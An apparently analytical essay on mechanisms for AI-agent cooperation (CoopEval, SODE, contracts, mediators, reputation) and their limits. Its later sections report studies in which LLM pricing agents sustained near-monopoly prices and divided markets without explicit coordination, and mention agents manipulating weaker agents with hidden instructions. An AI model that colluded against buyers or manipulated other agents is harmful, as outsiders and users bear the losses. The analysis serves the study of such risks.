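But the starting population can matter. In the example with grim trigger, defectors win if fewer than a quarter of the players start with grim trigger. At a share of one fifth, grim-trigger players average 1.04 and defectors average 1.08, so selection leads to mutual defection. There is no such threshold with a sound mediator. Delegators earn 2 with each other and 1 with a defector, while defectors earn 1 with everyone, so even a small group of delegators will grow. The same is true of players who sign and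 honour a sound contract. CoopEval started every simulation with equal shares, so its results can't show this difference.

The simulated selection is also strong. If a model stayed 0.1 units behind a rival throughout the 1,000 steps, its share relative to that rival's would fall by a factor of about 22,000. Real users may switch more slowly, or choose a model for reasons unrelated to these games.

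Tewolde and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the mechanisms are robust against strong models. That is true of the six configurations they tested, but selection can only reweight these six, not produce a new strategy. An agent trained specifically to exploit the survivors might find a weakness that none of the six had found. In the prisoner's dilemma, a sound mediator gives some protection in theory, because nobody can push a delegator's payoff below 1. A model that cooperates too readily under repetition has no such guarantee.

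### Unequal test conditions

CoopEval compares the mechanisms on the same games and models, but the mechanisms differ in more than their incentives. Players first vote on a design under contracts and mediation, which gives them a common plan. They have to find a plan through play under repetition and reputation, and an early mistake can affect later rounds.

Contracts and mediation both have this agreement stage, so it can't explain why contracts do better than mediation, but it may explain part of their lead over repetition. A fairer test would let players in a repeated game vote on a plan before the first round. The vote wouldn't need to be binding, because cooperation is already an equilibrium of the repeated game and players only have to agree on it. Giving players a sound contract or mediator from the start would separately measure how well they use one.

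The wording of the prompts differs too. After the players sign a contract, the prompt includes an instruction to "consider the contract when making your strategy decisions!" Under repetition and reputation, it includes a reminder that a player's action may influence others in future rounds. The mediation prompt describes the mediator's rule and adds delegation to the list of actions, but has no comparable encouragement. This difference might have given contracts a small advantage over mediation, which would be easy to check by running both without such remarks.

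The scores also leave out the cost of running a mechanism. If each player paid a fee for contracts while the other mechanisms were free, a fee of about 11% of the gain from full cooperation would cancel contracts' average lead over mediation, and a fee of about 21% would cancel their average lead over repetition.

Tewolde stresses that CoopEval compares only one or two implementations of each mechanism, and that others could change the ranking. Reputation most clearly deserves another attempt, because its players saw raw histories without an agreed way to judge them. Mediation could also improve, for example with a mediator that can see what the other player does.

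Newer models have superseded all six configurations. More capable models would probably narrow the gap between contracts and mediation, since much of it comes from GPT-4o and Qwen failing to delegate. Their effect on the results for reputation is harder to predict, because the configurations that did best with the other mechanisms did worst with reputation.

### Are contracts easier to understand?

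Tewolde suggests that contracts may rank first because of what he calls *strategic legibility*, which is how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payments openly. With a mediator, the agent's final choice is only whether to delegate. A reputation system requires the agent to interpret a history, predict the partner's behaviour from it and decide how to respond.

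This fits the overall order, and it would explain why the longer history in Reputation+ didn't help. Goodwill is an unlikely alternative explanation, because under every mechanism the most common justifications in the models' written reasoning were their own payoff and equilibrium play.

The stag hunt fits less well, since contracts came last and reputation came first. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. The two ideas are compatible if they apply to different steps. A signed contract with the right payments makes the last decision easy, but the players first have to work out and agree on those payments. Legibility may depend on the game as well as the mechanism. It is easier to act on the information that a partner hunts stag than on the information that a partner defected against someone who had defected.

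Nobody has yet measured legibility separately from success. Before play begins, an experimenter could describe each mechanism to a model and ask which action earns the most against a stated opponent. If legibility explains the ranking, the models should answer most accurately for contracts and least for reputation.

### What SODE adds

*SODE*, from May 2026, studies some of the same questions with five small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 Think), and two are ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B). All the tests use a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

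The test of direct reciprocity pairs each model with fixed programs for 30 rounds. Two of the programs are generous. They open with cooperation and always answer cooperation with cooperation. The other two are extortionate, opening with defection and returning cooperation only some of the time. The main measure is how much more often the model cooperates with the generous programs:

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop in cooperation after being exploited |
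|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 8B (reasoning)** | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B (reasoning)** | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| **Olmo 3 7B Think (reasoning)** | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.12 | −0.28 |

(The last column compares rounds after the partner exploited the model with rounds after both had cooperated.)

*SODE* describes the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit, but compliance can earn more points than defection. Against the harsher extortionate program, a player who always cooperates averages about 1.8 points per round, while one who always defects gets 1. A player who cares only about its own points should therefore prefer cooperating to constant defection, even though the program earns more than the cooperator. A model can do well on *SODE* and badly on CoopEval, or the reverse, because *SODE* measures whether models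 retaliate as people do and CoopEval measures what players earn.

The reasoning models often retaliated too much. In one reasoning sample, Qwen estimated the chance p that its partner would cooperate, calculated expected payoffs of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round but ignores the effect on later ones. The researchers then added a sentence reminding models that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous programs rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while Llama's barely changed. This suggests that a small change in wording could alter a mechanism's score, at least for some models.

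In the one-round reputation test, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who had a high public score than with those who had a low one, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. When told that future partners would see their choice, the reasoning models cooperated 12 points more often and the instruction-tuned models 4 points more often. These results support the idea that models can use a single score more easily than CoopEval's histories, although the two tests also used different models and games.

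In the group test, five copies of one model play ten-round matches, and some of them are prompted to cooperate persistently. With two such cooperators present, the other copies cooperated about 9 percentage points more often among reasoning models and about 10 points less often among instruction-tuned models. Prompting changes some of the players instead of the game, so this doesn't test a cooperation mechanism.

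*SODE* can't confirm or overturn CoopEval's ranking. It has no contracts or mediators, and its repeated matches have a known last round, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium between selfish players.

### A later addition to the ranking

Kundu and colleagues' August 2026 study of similarity scores is the closest thing to a second run of CoopEval. They rank similarity signals among the top three mechanisms tested, but warn that reliability depends on how the signal is produced and interpreted.

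In their results, cooperation rates differed drastically when preset formulas produced the similarity scores, and were much more consistent when the models judged their similarity themselves. The rank of similarity signals may therefore depend on who or what computes the score.

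## What each mechanism needs and whom it can harm

CoopEval's software does everything its mechanisms need: it enforces each contract, carries out each mediator's rule and keeps accurate records. In an open market, someone else has to do this, which is impossible for some transactions.

### Conditions outside the game

| Mechanism | What must hold outside the game | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
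| **Repetition** | The same players will probably meet again and can recognise each other | A known last meeting |
| **Reputation** | Lasting identities, accurate records and a shared way to read them | Cheap new names |
| **Mediation** | A third party that players trust and that can act for them | A mediator that departs from its announced rule |
| **Contracts** | Actions that others can check, enforceable terms and payoffs that players can transfer | A defector who can't or won't pay |
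| **Outside rewards** | Someone with a budget who can see the players' actions | A budget that runs out |
| **Fines** | An authority that can see the players' actions and collect money from them | Players beyond the authority's reach |
| **Seeing how the other decides** | Verified access to the program that will act, or a score that predicts this decision | An owner who changes the program after the check |

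Contracts and mediation, the two mechanisms with the highest scores in CoopEval, both depend on a third party. Repetition only requires agents to remember each other, as two agents that trade every week can. Tewolde and colleagues find its success under selection especially impressive because it needs no third party.

The third party also has to be honest. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma delegate, but with probability r player 2 has bribed the mediator to cooperate for player 1 and defect for player 2. Player 1 then expects 2(1 − r) from delegating and gets 1 by defecting instead, so delegating is worthwhile only if r is below 1/2. Delegating to an honest mediator never earns less than defecting, but if the mediator has been bribed, player 1 can get 0.

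Some contracts require players to transfer payoffs to each other, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that many payoffs can't be transferred in this way. Someone who gives up a treasured possession may lose far more than the recipient gains. A losing contract reduces a player's payoff without transferring it to anyone, but somebody still has to impose the loss.

### What AI agents have so far

Some AI agents already do things that these mechanisms could govern. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents, including seven whose developers emphasise using browsers and apps for tasks such as ordering and booking. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a count of more than 36,000 agents registered on one platform, Agentverse, by March 2026. That paper centres on Agentverse, and the count doesn't show how many of the agents trade or how many different owners they have.

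*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *agent infrastructure* for systems outside the agents that shape how they interact. The paper gives it three functions: tracing actions to an agent or its user, shaping interactions between agents, and detecting and repairing harm.

Tracing is most developed where an agent uses an ordinary online service. A bank, for example, knows which customer an agent acts for because the customer had to log in. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no comparable system existed for dealings between two agents. Login tokens also work for only one service, so they can't link an agent's conduct on one marketplace to its conduct on another, and a seller's record doesn't carry over.

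Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. This would make new names harder to obtain and give a court or platform somebody to fine. It would also endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. One compromise is for a trusted intermediary to hold the identity and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

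Agents can make payments and promises using many of the tools people use, such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the agreed conditions are met. An agent can also write a smart contract, which the other agent can inspect before relying on it. But a smart contract can act only on facts it receives from a reliable digital source, so it could enforce a promise about a posted price but would need an inspector's report to enforce one about the condition of a building. A commitment that exists only inside an agent is even weaker, because the user can shut the agent down.

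Seeing how another agent decides is harder to arrange. A certificate could describe the agent's tools, abilities and level of human oversight, but Chan and colleagues leave open how to verify that the certificate belongs to the agent presenting it. The certifier may also be careless. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

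Newer protocols may have closed some of these gaps since 2025. The gaps that need wide adoption will probably take longest to close. Two companies can set up an escrow account on their own, but an identity is useful only if other parties recognise it, so a reputation system that spans many marketplaces needs all of them to cooperate.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

Even when all the conditions hold, universal defection, with any contract refused, remains an equilibrium under all four CoopEval mechanisms. The mechanisms differ in what a player risks by trying to cooperate anyway. In the running example, if the other player defects regardless, the attempt has these results:

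| Attempt to cooperate | Result compared with defecting |
|---|---|
| **Cooperating in the first round of a repeated game** | Loses 1 |
| **Delegating to a sound mediator** | No difference |
| **Signing a contract that the other player refuses** | No difference |
| **Cooperating after both have signed a contract with a charge of 2** | Gains 1 |

Doubt about whether the other player will sign matters little, because a player who signs loses nothing if the other refuses. Once both have signed, the charge of 2 makes cooperating dominant, so neither needs to guess what the other will do.

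Repetition never removes the doubt in this way. Let p be the chance that the partner plays grim trigger, and suppose that the partner otherwise always defects. Compared with defecting throughout, playing grim trigger gains (2δ − 1) / (1 − δ) against the first kind of partner and loses 1 against the second. It is the better choice when

p ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

At δ = 0.8 this gives the 25% mentioned earlier, and at δ = 0.99 about 1%, but the figure never reaches zero. The same calculation applies in round 100, because the partner may have decided to defect from then on. A long record of cooperation should make a player more confident, but there is no round in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does.

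With a contract, the difficulty is getting the players to agree on one before the game starts. A contract that makes cooperation dominant can still divide the gains very unequally, so a player may refuse it in the hope of a better offer.

### How the same mechanisms sustain a cartel

So far, only the players' payoffs have counted. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each charges either 50 cents or $1. Eight buyers each want one unit. Six would pay up to $1.50 and two up to 75 cents. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. A seller who sells anything has a fixed cost of $1 and no other costs.

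| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 50 cents** | $1 and $1 | $6.50 |
| **One charges 50 cents, the other $1** | $3 and $0 | $6.50 |
| **Both charge $1** | $2 and $2 | $3.00 |

(A buyer's gain is the most that the buyer would pay, minus the price.)

The sellers face the prisoner's dilemma from the running example, where cooperating means charging the high price. If both raise their prices, their combined profit rises by $2 and the buyers lose $3.50. The other $1.50 is the value the product had for the two buyers who no longer buy it, and nobody gains it.

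Every mechanism that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also lets the sellers keep the price high. Under grim trigger, a seller who undercuts starts a permanent price war. A mediator could be a shared pricing service that sets the price at $1 if both sellers subscribe and at 50 cents if only one does. A contract could require a seller who undercuts to pay the other $2. Theorem 1 covers the high price because both sellers prefer it. It would not if the buyers counted as players, because the high price leaves them worse off.

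In CoopEval's version of the traveler's dilemma, two sellers set prices, and the pair scores highest when both post $5 instead of $2. The game has no buyers, so the score doesn't reflect what the higher price would cost them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else can amount to collusion and lower collective welfare, and they recommend using their research with caution. Chan and colleagues also warn that better cooperation between agents may harm people outside the group, including those less able to use the technology.

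### Evidence from pricing agents

Language models can keep prices high without contracts or mediators. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't suggest colluding, explain how demand worked or reveal that the rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

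The main experiment tested GPT-4 with two prompts, in 21 runs each. One included an instruction not to take actions that undermined profitability. The other included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher with the first, where combined profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

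With a unit cost of 1, the experiment's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would raise the sellers' combined profit by about 23 per period and cost buyers about 39.

Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' written plans. Of more than 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, according to an automated comparison. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with advice to avoid price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with lower prices over several periods, a milder punishment than grim trigger.

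Expected retaliation can therefore raise prices, as in the theory of repeated games. But fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned price wars, so this experiment can't show how much of the high pricing they explain. Fish and colleagues call them a contributing factor.

GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in their August 2026 revision that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. They acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one time horizon. They also note that asking a model about its intentions is no safeguard. When they asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

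Much simpler programs can also learn to cooperate in this way. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates what each action will earn in the long run, given what both players did last round. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then adjusts that estimate towards what it observed. Always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are all stable outcomes for these learners, so which one they reach depends on how they learn.

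Suppose two learners start by always defecting, and their estimates are too optimistic:

1. Mutual defection earns less than they estimated. Their estimate for defecting again falls until cooperating looks better.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls as well.
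3. Once cooperating looks better there too, they cooperate in every round. They have learned win-stay, lose-shift.

This requires win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium, which it isn't in the running example. If cooperating gave the partner 3 units instead of 2, win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium whenever the weight on the next round exceeded 1/2.

A more serious limitation is that the two learners share a single table of estimates, so they always change their behaviour together. Two shops that train their software separately don't have this advantage. The proof is better evidence that simple learning can produce cooperation than that it usually will.

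Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that machine-learning pricing software raised profit margins only when multiple competitors used it. If the software had only helped each station judge demand, a lone adopter should have gained too.

Collusion can take forms other than a common high price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models divided up markets, each specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also cites work on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping agents.

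### Is more cooperation safer?

Tewolde and colleagues present cooperation mechanisms as an answer to the safety problem that capable agents with different goals tend to defect. Chan and colleagues give a high-stakes example, in which competition may lead AI developers to invest too little in safety. With a commitment device, future agents that run AI companies could agree not to build systems above certain capability levels without sufficient safeguards, as long as others do the same.

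Two developers who agree to hold back a risky product could face the same payoffs (2, 3, 0 and 1) as two sellers in a cartel who agree to hold back a discount, and a contract would work equally well for both pairs. A score based only on the players' payoffs would be the same in both cases, even though outsiders gain from the developers' restraint and lose from the sellers'.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues treat conflict and collusion as separate dangers of systems with many agents. A mechanism that reduces conflict may increase collusion. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluators should ask who benefits and who is harmed, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer.

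He proposes that designers publish a *mechanism card*, modelled on the model cards in which AI companies describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. The card would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the version tested, its measured performance and any safety failures testers observed. Testers can observe only the failures they look for, so the card should also require tests on games in which outsiders have something to lose. In the pricing example, testers would add buyers who make no strategic choices and report the buyers' gain beside the sellers' profits.

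These mechanisms can also harm the players themselves. An agent that misunderstands its user may commit money to something the user doesn't want, and a stronger agent may be able to manipulate a weaker one with hidden instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that a user could restrict an agent to partners no more capable than itself, or review important actions before the agent takes them. They also suggest that two users could agree to reverse a payment if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. The grounds for reversal would have to be narrow, since a defector who could easily recover the charge would have little reason to honour the contract. Tewolde says his group is now studying whether cooperation can survive stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

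The case for testing first is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment needed only repeated play and a view of each other's prices to collude, so withholding contracts and mediators would not have stopped them. A new contract or mediation service could still make collusion easier to start and harder to break, but its operator can read the terms before enforcing them and could refuse agreements about prices while accepting those about delivery. Nobody can screen an unspoken understanding between sellers this way, because it has no terms to read.
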